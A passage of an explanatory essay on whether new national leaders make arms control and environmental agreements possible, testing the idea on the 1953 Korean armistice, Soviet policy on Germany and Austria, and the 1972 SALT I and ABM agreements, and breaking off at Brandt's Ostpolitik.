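# New leaders and openings for arms control and environmental agreements

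## How can a new leader make an agreement possible, and how would we know?

International agreements on weapons and the environment have often followed a change of leader in one of the states that signed them. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in the Soviet Union in March 1985, and in December 1987 he and the US president, Ronald Reagan, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a whole class of missiles. Richard Nixon became US president in 1969 and signed two agreements with the Soviet Union in 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and SALT I, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change fits the pattern less well, because Barack Obama, the US president who pressed for it, had held office since 2009 and changed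 his policy after his re-election.

Historians and political scientists disagree about whether the new leader in such sequences made the agreement possible, or whether it was coming anyway and anyone in office that year would have signed it. A diplomat's view on this affects whether they keep a draft ready for the next election or watch military budgets and opinion polls.

*Leadership change* here means the replacement of the person who holds a state's effective executive power, by election, death, succession or removal. A new prime minister under the same dictator does not count, and neither does a re-election. A *window* is a limited period in which states can conclude an agreement that was previously out of reach. *Deeper conditions* are causes that would affect any leader, such as the military balance, economic strain, technology, public opinion or a recent crisis. A *hawk* is a leader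 known for favouring confrontation with a rival, and a *dove* is one known for favouring compromise. *Ratification* is a state's formal consent to be bound by a treaty. In the United States it needs the approval of two thirds of the senators voting, so if all 100 vote, 34 opponents can block a treaty that the president has already signed.

### What a new leader can change

The simplest possibility is that the new leader wants something different. Pilster, Böhmelt and Tago (2015), in *Political Leadership Changes and the Withdrawal from Military Coalition Operations, 1946–2001*, argue that leaders' basic beliefs about threats and the use of force stay fairly stable while they are in office, so a real change of policy usually requires a new leader. Their opening example is Spain, where José Zapatero won the March 2004 election after promising to leave Iraq and within two months had brought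 home the 1,300 Spanish soldiers there. When a reviewer objected that George W. Bush was a counterexample, they replied with a study of his beliefs before and after the attacks of September 2001, in which only three of ten measures had shifted significantly.

Leaders who want the same thing can also read the evidence differently. In a roundtable on the political scientist Robert Jervis that opens with Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Casler and Yarhi-Milo recall that Winston Churchill raised the alarm about Germany soon after Hitler took power, while Neville Chamberlain came to share his view only in March 1939. A leader who began a policy has a further reason to misread the evidence, since bad news about the policy also reflects badly on the leader's judgment. A successor can read the same reports without having to defend that earlier decision.

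Leaders also build up commitments in office. Some factions support a leader only if a policy continues, allies expect promises to be kept, and a leader who has spent years selling a policy looks foolish dropping it. Pilster and colleagues call this entrapment. A successor often relies on a different support coalition (the social groups and parties that keep a leader in office) and can drop the old policy more easily.

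Pilster and colleagues tested these three ideas together on 143 troop contributions by 62 states to military coalitions. Nineteen of the contributions (13%) ended in early withdrawal. A change of leader during the operation raised the likelihood of withdrawal by about ten percentage points on average, which is large relative to that base rate, though the estimate is less certain in their simplest and fullest models than in the two between. They could not tell which of the three ideas explained the effect. They also studied how states break commitments, whereas signing a treaty means making one. The freedom that lets a new leader sign a treaty their predecessor refused also lets them withdraw from existing treaties.

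Credibility, by contrast, depends on what other people believe about the leader. At home, voters and senators who cannot judge a missile treaty themselves may judge it by who presents it, which is why many people think hawks have an advantage in making peace. Abroad, the rival has to decide whether a friendly speech is sincere. Jervis argued that such signals persuade only when the sender gives something up by sending them. A new leader has no personal record of breaking promises, which helps, but also none of keeping them. A rival who has just seen one leader replace another has reason to wonder about the new leader's successor too.

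### Why the leader may matter less than it seems

A long tradition in political science holds that all this matters little. Kenneth Waltz, its best-known modern exponent, explained the conduct of states mainly by their relative power and position in a world with no government above them. Casler and Yarhi-Milo compare states in this theory to billiard balls, whose insides don't affect how they move. Waltz accepted that leaders influence a state's goals, but he thought this hardly mattered because every state has to put its own security first. On this view, two rivals that can destroy each other, and are both spending heavily on the weapons to do it, will look for a limit whoever governs them.

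Byman and Pollack (2001), in *Let Us Now Praise Great Men*, reply that states clearly differ in what they want. Some are content with their position, while others will risk their own safety to improve it, and leaders have a good deal of influence on this. Byman and Pollack argue that individuals matter most when one person holds concentrated power, when institutions are in conflict, or in times of great change. Fred Greenstein, who studied the personalities of US presidents, described when individuals matter less. As the political science site Good Authority summarises the idea, leaders are interchangeable in routine business and would all react the same way in an extreme emergency, so individuals have room to make a difference between those extremes.

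A subtler objection is that the conditions that lead to a treaty may also bring the leader to power. If a party chooses a reformer because the economy is failing, the failing economy may have caused both the reformer's rise and the treaty, and the treaty may be wrongly credited to the reformer. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, faced this problem when they asked whether national leaders affect economic growth. Voters tend to re-elect governments in good times, and fast growth makes coups less likely, so growth also affects who governs. They therefore looked only at the 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths is unrelated to the economy. Growth changed after the deaths of autocrats but not after the deaths of democratic leaders.

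The mathematics behind their test is useful well beyond economics. In their model, the extra variation in growth that comes from swapping one leader for another is

2θ²σ²(1 − ρ)

where θ is how strongly a leader affects the outcome, σ² is how much leaders differ from one another, and ρ is how closely a successor tends to resemble the predecessor. The whole expression goes to zero if any one part fails. A very powerful office (high θ) will still produce no change if the system keeps choosing the same sort of person (ρ near 1). So a leadership change that brings nothing new does not show that leaders are powerless.

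We don't know how far the result for autocrats applies to treaties. It might suggest that a new Soviet general secretary could change more than a new US president, but US presidents have more freedom to act in foreign policy than on the economy. Jones and Olken also looked for changes in wars after leaders' deaths and found nothing unusual, but they warned that wars are too rare to draw a firm conclusion from their sample.

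### Three tests

No single fact about a case will separate the leader from the conditions, but three questions together get some way.

**Did policy move soon after the change, while conditions stayed the same?** The textbook example is Russia in 1762. After six years of war with Russia, Austria and France, Prussia looked close to defeat. Then the Empress Elizabeth, who loathed Prussia, died. Her successor, Peter III, idolised the Prussian king, made peace at once and ordered his armies home, though the military balance had not changed. But Peter's wife Catherine overthrew him within months, and she did not take Russia back into the war. Russia may have had other reasons to want out, or it may be easier to keep a peace than to make one.

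Treaties need a less strict version of this test because they take so long to write. DeCamp reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026) that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said a new nuclear treaty with the United States would need very lengthy talks among experts. We can therefore learn little from the date of signature, and should look instead for the first change of position, such as a new offer or a dropped demand.

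**Would the likely alternative leader have done the same?** The answer is a *counterfactual*, a reasoned claim about what would have happened if one thing, here the leader, had been different. Counterfactuals have a poor reputation among historians, some of whom regard them as parlour games that let people prove whatever they already believed. *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (Levy, 2015) sets out rules to make them more disciplined. The imagined change should be small and easy to picture. A different leader often qualifies, because a close election or sudden death could easily have turned out differently while the economy and the military balance stayed the same. The prediction should also be short-term, since one that depends on five steps, each 80% likely, has only about a one in three chance of being right. And it should allow for other people reacting in ways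 that push events back towards their original course.

Joseph Nye, another political scientist, suggests comparing a leader with the most plausible contender for the job at the time. He applied this test to twentieth-century US presidents in *How much does Trump matter?* (The Strategist, 2017) and concluded that the country would probably have become the leading power in some form anyway, but that its presidents strongly affected when and how. Leaders may likewise determine the timing and terms of a treaty, while conditions determine the rest.

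The test has a weakness, because a change of leader can be easy to imagine while its effect on the outcome is very uncertain. The 2003 Iraq war is an example. Al Gore lost the presidency in 2000 by a few disputed ballots in Florida, so a Gore victory would have required only a tiny change to history. Nye thinks President Gore would probably not have invaded Iraq. Frank Harvey, in a detailed and contested study that Levy discusses, concludes that Gore probably would have.

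**Had the move begun before the change?** François Hollande won the French presidency in May 2012 and pulled France's combat troops out of Afghanistan by November. The whole coalition already planned to hand security over to the Afghan government about two years later, so Hollande brought an exit forward. Similarly, a new leader may inherit well-advanced talks and sign what a predecessor's negotiators wrote. This test requires the least speculation because the evidence is usually in the diplomatic record, so it deserves a good deal of weight.

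The tests can disagree, and an agreement may well need both a willing leader and favourable conditions. Levy uses the analogy of a pass dropped near the end of a football game. Catching it would have won the game, but that does not necessarily make it the game's most important event. Similarly, even if a treaty would have failed without a particular leader, it might also have failed without any of several other things.

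### The trouble with a list of successes

A list of treaties that each followed a change of leader cannot show that new leaders make agreements more likely, because it leaves out the cases where no treaty was signed. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, demonstrates this problem in research on economic growth. Scholars trying to explain rapid growth had studied the leading examples of the time: Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments tightly controlled trade unions, so the scholars concluded that controlling labour helped growth. When Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries on the same scale, the relationship disappeared, because many slow-growing countries also repressed their unions.

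For treaties, the same check means counting four kinds of period: new leader and agreement, new leader and no agreement, no new leader and agreement, and neither. A list of successes leaves out every new leader who reached no agreement. It is also easy to underestimate how often a new leader and an agreement would coincide by chance. If two rival states each change leaders every six years, at unrelated times, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them has changed leaders in the three years before a randomly chosen date. Three quarters of their treaties would then follow a recent leadership change even if leaders had no influence.

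Byman and Pollack say they chose "easy" cases, in which the individual's influence was obvious, because they wanted to generate ideas about leaders, not yet to test them. The famous agreements have the same limitation.

They have also varied in how long they lasted. New START, the 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons and the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, with little agreement on what should come next. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the US, Chinese and Russian presidents promised dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen in November, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks.

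| Year | New or re-elected leader | Agreement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Dwight Eisenhower in the United States (January); Stalin's successors in the Soviet Union (March) | Korean armistice | Still in place, with no peace treaty |
| 1972 | Richard Nixon, in office from 1969 | SALT I and the ABM Treaty | SALT I ran out in 1977; the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
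| 1987 | Mikhail Gorbachev, in power from 1985 | INF Treaty | Ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew |
| 2010 | Barack Obama, in office from 2009 | New START | Expired in February 2026 |
| 2015 | Barack Obama, re-elected in 2012 | Paris Agreement | In force; the United States left for the second time in January 2026 |

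## Did Stalin's death in 1953 open a chance that was missed?

Joseph Stalin died on 5 March 1953, six weeks after Dwight Eisenhower became US president. Both sides of the Cold War now had new leaders, while war continued in Korea, Germany was divided, and foreign troops occupied Austria. Historians still argue about whether the two sides could have settled much more of this than they did.

No single person took Stalin's place. Georgy Malenkov became prime minister, Vyacheslav Molotov ran foreign policy, Lavrenty Beria controlled the police and intelligence services, and Nikita Khrushchev was building power in the Communist Party. At the funeral on 9 March, Malenkov spoke of peaceful coexistence between capitalism and socialism. A few days later he told the Soviet parliament that agreement could resolve any dispute, including those with the United States. Eisenhower answered on 16 April with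 his "Chance for Peace" speech, in which he asked for proof: an end to the Korean War, a treaty for Austria, the release of prisoners of war, serious disarmament talks and freedom for Eastern Europe. On 11 May the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, called for a summit of the great powers.

The speeches from Moscow were less new than they seemed. Roberts (2008), in *A Chance for Peace*, a study of the Soviet foreign ministry's files, points out that Malenkov had called for a great-power peace pact in October 1952, in a report that Stalin had edited. The new leaders' actions were more novel. They dropped Stalin's claims on Turkish territory, began to repair relations with Yugoslavia, restored relations with Israel and, above all, changed course on Korea.

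### Korea

By early 1952 the negotiators in Korea had agreed on everything except prisoners. The US-led United Nations side held about 47,000 Chinese and North Korean prisoners who said they would violently resist being sent home, and President Harry Truman refused to force them. The Communist side demanded the return of every prisoner, citing the Geneva Convention. According to Sino-NK's *The Rhetorical Politics of Ending the Korean War* (2023), Stalin opposed ending the war throughout 1952, and in August he urged "endurance and patience" on Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, who was more open to peace talks.

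Two weeks after Stalin's death, his successors reversed his policy on the Korean War. On 19 March the USSR Council of Ministers (1953) approved letters to the Chinese and North Korean leaders, Mao Zedong and Kim Il Sung, calling it incorrect to continue the existing line. Mao and Kim were to accept an exchange of sick and wounded prisoners, which the UN commander, General Mark Clark, had proposed on 22 February, and use it to settle the whole prisoner question. Prisoners who insisted on going home would go at once, and the rest would go to a neutral country until the two sides resolved their cases. The ministers' view of the United States had not improved, and they still accused it of seeking world domination.

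Zhou announced the prisoner plan at the end of March, and full talks resumed in April. Eisenhower's administration later claimed that its threats to use nuclear weapons had forced the Communists to settle. But Barnes, in *Ending the Korean War*, shows that the threats came in May, after the Communist side had made its main concessions. They were also vague. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, gave a hint to the Indian prime minister, assuming it would reach Beijing, and India denied passing it on.

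Barnes gives more weight to a resolution that India had steered through the UN General Assembly in December 1952, against the votes of the Soviet bloc. Under this plan, a neutral commission would take custody of prisoners who refused to go home, their governments would have a set time to persuade them to return, and a political conference would take up the remaining cases. Eisenhower's election helped the plan indirectly. Britain, Canada and others feared that a general in the White House might widen the war, so they wanted a settlement proposed before he took office, and the outgoing Truman administration was too weak to stop them. The terms both sides accepted in June 1953 closely followed India's, and they signed the armistice on 27 July.

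Korea passes the first of the three tests well, since Soviet policy moved within two weeks of Stalin's death while the front line and the costs of the war stayed much the same. On the second test, nothing suggests that Molotov or Beria would have kept the war going in Malenkov's place, so the armistice of July 1953 seems to have depended on Stalin being gone but not on who succeeded him. The third test complicates the case, because the war would probably have ended on similar terms at some point. The Indian plan was already three months old when Stalin died, Kim was desperate to rebuild his country, and Mao was tired of spending money he needed elsewhere.

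### Germany and the fall of Beria

Germany mattered more to both sides. In March 1952 Stalin had offered a peace treaty for a united Germany with its own army but barred from any alliance against its former enemies. The United States, Britain and France replied that Germans must first hold free elections, and that the resulting government must be allowed to join a defensive alliance in Western Europe. *Stalin's German Policy after Stalin* calls the Western insistence on elections clear and simple but unrealistic in the circumstances. Meanwhile the West planned to rearm West Germany inside a joint European army, the European Defence Community.

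More than 120,000 people left East Germany for the West in the first four months of 1953, as its government forced the pace of socialism. The Soviet leaders discussed the crisis on 27 May. Most of what we know about Beria's part comes from the men who arrested him a month later, in the CPSU Central Committee's *Transcript of the CPSU CC Plenum Meetings Regarding Beria’s Views* (1953). Molotov testified that Beria had wanted to give up building socialism in East Germany and accept a united, capitalist Germany, and that he himself had insisted on criticising only the speed. Khrushchev accused Beria of handing 18 million Germans to the Americans.

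They needed to portray Beria as a traitor, so their word alone is weak evidence. But Malenkov's papers make the story easier to believe. They include a speech he prepared for East German leaders visiting Moscow on 2 June. In *Malenkov on the German Question, 2 June 1953*, Roberts says he thinks Malenkov almost certainly delivered it. The speech argued that a united Germany could only be a "bourgeois-democratic" state, and that keeping two Germanies meant heading for a third world war. A month later Malenkov denounced Beria for holding much the same opinion.

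The East German government relaxed its programme but kept the higher work quotas it had imposed. On 16 and 17 June, protests grew into a nationwide revolt. By a Soviet internal count, some 450,000 people went on strike. Soviet troops put down the revolt. Beria's colleagues arrested him within days and denounced him at the Central Committee meeting of 2–7 July.

Soviet policy on German unity formally survived all this. In August Moscow again proposed a provisional government for the whole country, though it dropped an idea, raised that spring, of withdrawing the occupying troops as soon as that government was formed. The events did more damage to the leaders who might have made concessions. When Khrushchev engineered Malenkov's removal as prime minister in early 1955, the charges included siding with Beria on Germany. That July, Central Committee members attacked Molotov for stalling on Austria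 and Yugoslavia. A new leader who is secure in office may have more freedom than his predecessor, but these men were still competing for the job, and each could use a rival's foreign policy against him.

### Austria and Geneva

The foreign ministers of the four occupying powers met in Berlin in early 1954 but reached no agreement on Germany or Austria. Molotov wanted to keep a small Soviet force in Austria until there was a German peace treaty. In January 1955 his officials proposed dropping the link to a German treaty, and he announced the change in February. In April the Austrian chancellor, Julius Raab, went to Moscow and promised that his country would stay neutral. On 15 May the four powers signed the Austrian State Treaty, which ended the occupation.

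Roberts explains the timing by events in Germany. After the French parliament rejected the European army in August 1954, the Western powers decided to bring West Germany directly into NATO, their military alliance. That made a German peace treaty unlikely, so troops in Austria were no longer much use as a bargaining chip, while a neutral Austria could serve as a model for Germany. By the first test, then, the Austrian treaty owes less to Stalin's death, more than two years earlier, than to new conditions, though we can't know whether Stalin would have drawn the same conclusion from them.

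On 10 May 1955, the week of the Austrian treaty, Moscow also proposed large cuts in armed forces under an international control agency, leading towards a ban on nuclear weapons. When the leaders of the four powers met in Geneva from 18 to 23 July, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other plans of their military installations and allow each other to photograph them from the air. Khrushchev dismissed this as spying. The Americans would have learned more from the exchange, because the Soviet Union kept far more of its military secret.

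No arms agreement followed, partly because negotiators focused mostly on Germany. The summit's only concrete result was a foreign ministers' conference that autumn, where disarmament was one of four agenda items. Western governments were by then under some pressure to offer the Soviet Union a security arrangement. In American polling in Britain, France, Italy and West Germany, 38% of respondents favoured replacing NATO with a system that included both superpowers, and 19% preferred NATO. The Western ministers offered a security treaty, but only in return for all-German elections and reunification. When Molotov refused the elections, the offer lapsed.

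Distrust also played a part. In *Getting Your Message Across*, Bowen (2021) argues that US officials believed reassuring moves from Moscow when Soviet leaders had visibly risked their own political positions to make them, for instance by going against the military. In his view, US officials misread both the May 1955 disarmament plan and the Austrian treaty. According to Ullrich, in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, most US policymakers rejected signs of Soviet change until 1956, mainly because they saw the new leaders as Stalinists. That view was understandable, since these men had served Stalin for decades and so lacked the advantage a new leader can gain from having no record.

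### A real chance or a tactical pause?

Within months of Stalin's death, some observers, including Deutscher (1953), believed that Malenkov's government had begun to explore a retreat from Germany. Those who believe in a missed chance blame Washington and Bonn for not testing Soviet intentions. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, wanted his country firmly tied to the West and had no interest in neutrality. Eisenhower had asked for deeds in his April 1953 speech, and Roberts considers all the speech's demands met by mid-1955 except freedom for Eastern Europe. Roberts thinks the chance lasted until late 1955. He considers Molotov the main advocate of a settlement, and argues that a more flexible Western answer to Soviet proposals for European security might have strengthened him against Khrushchev.

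Most historians are more sceptical and think any opening in 1953 was brief at best. They argue that a divided Soviet leadership wanted calm abroad while it fought over the succession, and hoped to stop West German rearmament without giving up anything important. British officials took a similar view at the time. In NATO's *Amendments proposed by the UK Delegation* (1954), they attributed Soviet talk of coexistence to a wish to keep tension manageable, and called it a reflection of Western strength. If they were right, Western concessions might have removed the pressure that had produced this talk. At a Library of Congress roundtable fifty years after Stalin's death, reported by Urschel, scholars said Eisenhower had not seen the death as a good opportunity for significant détente either.

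The Soviet documents contain much tactical reasoning. In April 1953 four senior officials recommended a provisional German government to Molotov partly because it would undermine the Western demand for elections. Molotov's draft instructions for the Berlin conference listed exploiting Western divisions to disrupt West German rearmament as the first aim. Malenkov told the Central Committee in 1955 that he had considered the German question "only from the tactical point of view", though he was defending himself against serious charges and had good reason to play down his sincerity.

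The best evidence for a real chance comes from a closed meeting of the Soviet leadership on 6 November 1955, where there was no Western audience to impress. Molotov had returned from the foreign ministers' conference to ask permission to offer all-German elections, with most foreign troops leaving within three months, provided that the united Germany stayed neutral. Khrushchev warned that the West might accept the withdrawal and that the East Germans would feel betrayed, and the rest of the leadership backed him. He knew roughly what he was turning down, because the KGB had given him a full translation of the Western negotiating paper nine days earlier. But even Molotov defended his plan partly as a tactic, because Germans saw the West as the side that wanted elections.

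This is fairly strong evidence that who ruled in Moscow mattered. *Soviet foreign policy, 1953–1962* (2010), a chapter in *The Cambridge History of the Cold War*, similarly argues that the supreme leader's vast power made Soviet policy highly personal throughout the decade. But a new leader was not enough in itself, as the successions of 1982 and 1984 brought no comparable opening.

Deborah Welch Larson, a political scientist whose argument Roberts takes up, considers an opportunity missed only if both sides wanted an agreement and a plausible sequence of events could have led to one. The second condition is harder to meet for an agreement than for an offer. If Molotov had won the argument in November 1955, the Soviet Union would have offered free elections in exchange for a neutral Germany. But the Western powers had insisted since 1952 that a united Germany must be free to choose its allies,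 and by 1955 they had West Germany in NATO. A settlement therefore required both a win for Molotov and a change of position in Washington, London, Paris and Bonn, and the records from Moscow give little reason to expect that the Western governments would have changed theirs.

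## Did the 1972 arms agreements need Nixon?

On 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first agreements to limit the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and the Soviet Union. Brezhnev had led the Soviet Communist Party since 1964, so the recent change of leader was in Washington, where Nixon had succeeded Lyndon Johnson in January 1969. Johnson had come within a day of announcing a summit on the same subject in August 1968, and his officials had already drafted terms much like the ones Nixon signed, though Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, took the credit.

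### What the two agreements limited

The ABM Treaty limited anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming warheads. The State Department (1972) set out its terms in a letter to Nixon. Neither country could defend its whole territory, but each could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors in each. The treaty also banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. Each side would monitor the other with its own satellites and similar means, and a joint commission would handle complaints. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests.

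The freeze on offensive launchers in SALT I, formally the Interim Agreement, was to last five years.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based long-range missiles | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers before the agreement | 656 | 740 |
| Highest number of submarine launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Highest number of modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

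A country could exceed its earlier number of submarine launchers only by scrapping older launchers, so the totals stayed at about 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union. The 38% Soviet lead was less alarming than it looked, because the agreement did not cover bombers, of which the United States had more, or limit the number of warheads on each missile. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* explains that both sides could fit MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which allow one missile to send several warheads to different targets.

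The case for limiting missile defences began with each superpower's belief that the other would not attack as long as it expected a devastating reply. If one side builds interceptors, the other fears that its reply will no longer get through, and it adds missiles to overwhelm them. Even defences that look feeble against a full attack can cause this fear. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 800. The attacker's 200 interceptors would make little difference against the full 1,000, but they might stop most of the surviving 200. A defence could therefore make it more tempting to strike first, and agreeing not to build one would remove a reason to build more missiles.

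### What Johnson left behind

According to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), American leaders first put this argument to Soviet leaders in June 1967, when Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, made the case over lunch. A photograph caption at the National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused".

The American record of the talks, Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, shows Kosygin arguing that offensive weapons were the real cause of tension. He was shocked that McNamara had publicly compared the cost of offence and defence, and would discuss limits only if they covered both. McNamara and Johnson replied that they also wanted limits on both. Kosygin then said that the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East had to come first. Johnson repeatedly asked him for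 a time and place for talks, but he gave none.

Johnson kept trying, and the Soviet position softened while the Vietnam War went on. The change began before the Senate voted on money for a US missile defence system in the summer of 1968, though the vote may have helped. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the correspondence quotes a letter of 21 June in which Kosygin already hoped for a concrete exchange of views "before long". On 24 June the Senate refused by 52 votes to 34 to block the money, according to *90th Congress > Senate > Vote 469*, an entry in Voteview's database of roll calls. Three days later Kosygin agreed to announce talks.

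On 1 July 1968 Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would hold talks. In August he approved a negotiating plan, according to an internal history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which prepared American negotiating positions. The plan would freeze land-based missile launchers and missile submarines, limit each side to an equal number of fixed anti-missile launchers, and ban missile defences at sea or on vehicles. It left out aircraft and MIRVs, and it allowed the United States to check compliance with its own satellites. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, also suggested a joint commission to clear up doubts. Nearly all of this reappeared in the 1972 agreements. The 1968 plan was stricter in some respects, since it also covered medium-range missiles and banned mobile offensive ones.

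On 19 August the Soviet leaders invited Johnson to Leningrad, and the White House prepared to announce the summit on the 21st. On the night of the 20th Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia to end its liberal reforms, and Johnson called off the announcement. He still wanted a meeting, and that autumn the Soviets accepted four American principles for an agreement and proposed additions. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, Clark Clifford, who had replaced McNamara, still urged Johnson to go ahead after Nixon won the November election, warning that "it could be a year" before Nixon's team was ready. Nixon told Moscow that he "seriously objected" to a summit before he took office, and the Soviets lost interest. The talks opened in November 1969, about a year after Clifford's warning.

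Meanwhile the military balance was shifting. In late 1966 American officials expected the Soviet Union to have between 800 and 1,100 land-based long-range missiles in service by mid-1971. By May 1972 it had about 1,618, counting those under construction. In the spring of 1968 William Foster, the head of the arms control agency, had opposed proposing a freeze to Moscow because he thought the Soviet leaders would consider it heavily weighted towards the United States. A freeze became easier for them to accept as they built more missiles.

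The American defence programme also faced strong opposition at home. Nixon's version, Safeguard, called for 14 sites, mainly to protect US missiles and bombers. Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* recounts that Safeguard's Senate opponents united in August 1969 behind an amendment by Margaret Chase Smith, a Republican, that would have stopped all spending on it. The amendment failed on 6 August on a 50–50 tie, and Vice President Spiro Agnew added an unneeded vote against it. Another amendment, to allow research but not deployment, failed the same day by 49 to 51. A year later the Senate approved more Safeguard sites, but only by 52 to 47, as Voteview records. A president who wanted to defend the whole country would have needed this Senate's approval.

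### What Nixon and Kissinger added

Nixon and Kissinger pursued a wider policy of *détente*, or easing of tensions. *Building the Road to Beijing, 1969–1976* (Bečka, 2008) describes it as an attempt to draw the Soviet Union and China into a more stable international order while negotiating from a position of strength. One of its methods was linkage: Nixon wanted progress on arms to depend on Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War and settling the conflict in the Middle East.

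Linkage predated Nixon's presidency, as Kosygin had linked the same issues at Glassboro. The historian Mark Rice, reviewing the declassified documents on SALT, finds that Nixon would not let linkage slow the arms talks very much. In May 1972, two weeks before the summit, Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's ports, but Brezhnev still received him in Moscow. By then the Soviet leaders evidently wanted an agreement enough to set Vietnam aside.

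The private channel had a clearer effect. From early 1969 Kissinger met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, without telling most of the US government what they discussed. Gerard Smith, Foster's successor at the arms control agency, led the official talks. In July 1970 Dobrynin told Kissinger that Moscow would accept an agreement on defences alone, together with one on accidental nuclear war or war started by a third party. This nearly reversed Kosygin's position in 1967, when he refused to discuss defences separately. The Soviet leadership had not changed since then, so the more likely causes are the growth of the Soviet missile force and the American decision to start building defences, which gave Moscow something to stop.

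Now it was the Americans who insisted on covering both kinds of weapon. The official talks stalled that autumn, partly because the Soviet delegation wanted to count US nuclear-armed aircraft in Europe. Nixon wrote to Kosygin in February 1971, Kissinger and Dobrynin worked on a compromise, and on 20 May the two governments announced that they would write a treaty on defences and freeze some offensive weapons alongside it. That combination made the 1972 agreements possible, but Rice finds it unclear how much of it came from Kissinger's channel and how much from the official talks. Smith complained that Kissinger's wording was imprecise.

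Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst who read the same documents, is harsher, arguing in Arms Control Wonk's *Nixon, Kissinger, and SALT* (2012) that the secrecy did not produce better terms. Soviet negotiators knew about the private channel when their American counterparts did not, and sometimes tried to exploit this. In March 1972, less than two months before the summit, Nixon asked Kissinger whether they even wanted submarine missiles in the agreement. Kissinger said he thought not but did not see how they could go against the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. Kissinger then largely accepted the Soviet numbers. Rice puts this down to Nixon's wish for an agreement before the November election.

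China gave Nixon some leverage that Johnson had lacked. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, and in July 1971 Nixon announced that he would visit Beijing, a trip that a Democrat would probably have found harder to defend at home. Soviet leaders feared that the United States and China would grow closer at their expense. Planning for a Moscow summit advanced that summer, and Washington and Moscow announced it in October. The news about China may well have hurried Brezhnev, but it came two months after the May compromise, so it cannot explain that agreement. The quarrel between Moscow and Beijing was also much older than Nixon's presidency.

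### Would Humphrey have signed?

Nixon beat Hubert Humphrey, Johnson's vice president, by less than one percentage point in 1968, so a Humphrey victory is a counterfactual worth considering. Humphrey would have inherited a negotiating position that his own administration had approved, and the Soviet leaders would have had no reason to wait for a different president. Humphrey's running mate, Edmund Muskie, told the Senate in 1969 that he would support the amendment against deploying Safeguard, according to the Congressional Record. The Vietnam War had soured relations with Moscow, and Hagopian notes in *The "Frustrated Hawks," Tet 1968, and the Transformation of American Politics* that there was little clear difference between the two candidates on the war.

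Humphrey would have faced the same broad conditions. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that both superpowers used arms control to contain threats to their shared dominance, including the German question, the spread of nuclear weapons and restlessness among their allies. These concerns had already produced the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under different presidents. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) describes an earlier book by Cameron as showing that Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon all struggled to reconcile their own convictions about the arms race with public demands. Nixon did not come to office wanting to give up missile defence, but Krepon thinks he reluctantly accepted that Congress would not pay for a nationwide system and that industry could not build one that worked.

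There are three good reasons to doubt that Humphrey could have reached the same agreements. If Foster was right about how a freeze looked from Moscow in 1968, an early offer from Humphrey might have failed, and the Soviet leaders might have held out until their missile force had caught up. Humphrey might also have cancelled the American missile defence system in 1969, which would have left him with less to trade for a freeze. Kenneth Rush, the deputy defence secretary, later called the system a "catalyst" for the agreements, since missile defences worried the Soviet side most. Finally, a treaty needed the support of two thirds of the Senate, and only 50 senators voted against Safeguard in 1969. Humphrey would have needed at least 17 supporters of missile defence, and they might have trusted him less than they trusted Nixon.

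Humphrey would probably have signed a treaty limiting missile defences in his first term, along with some sort of freeze on offensive missiles, though the freeze is less certain. He would also have faced an election in 1972, with the same temptation to reach a deal before it.

The larger difference might have been over MIRVs. Smith wanted both sides to stop testing them during the talks, but Kissinger and the Joint Chiefs opposed this because MIRVs were an important American advantage. A Humphrey administration might have listened more to the arms control agency. But Johnson's committee had agreed in August 1968 to go ahead with the flight tests, and by the time the talks opened the United States had been testing for over a year.

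### Brandt and the treaties with the East

The case that the individual leader mattered is stronger in West Germany, which also got a new leader in 1969. The Christian Democrats, who had led every government since 1949, again won the most seats that year. But the liberal Free Democrats chose to govern with Willy Brandt's Social Democrats, and he became chancellor in October. His coalition had only five votes more than the 249 it needed in parliament, the Bundestag. On 28 November his government signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which its predecessor had put off signing. The Soviet Union had agreed to ratify it only four days earlier.

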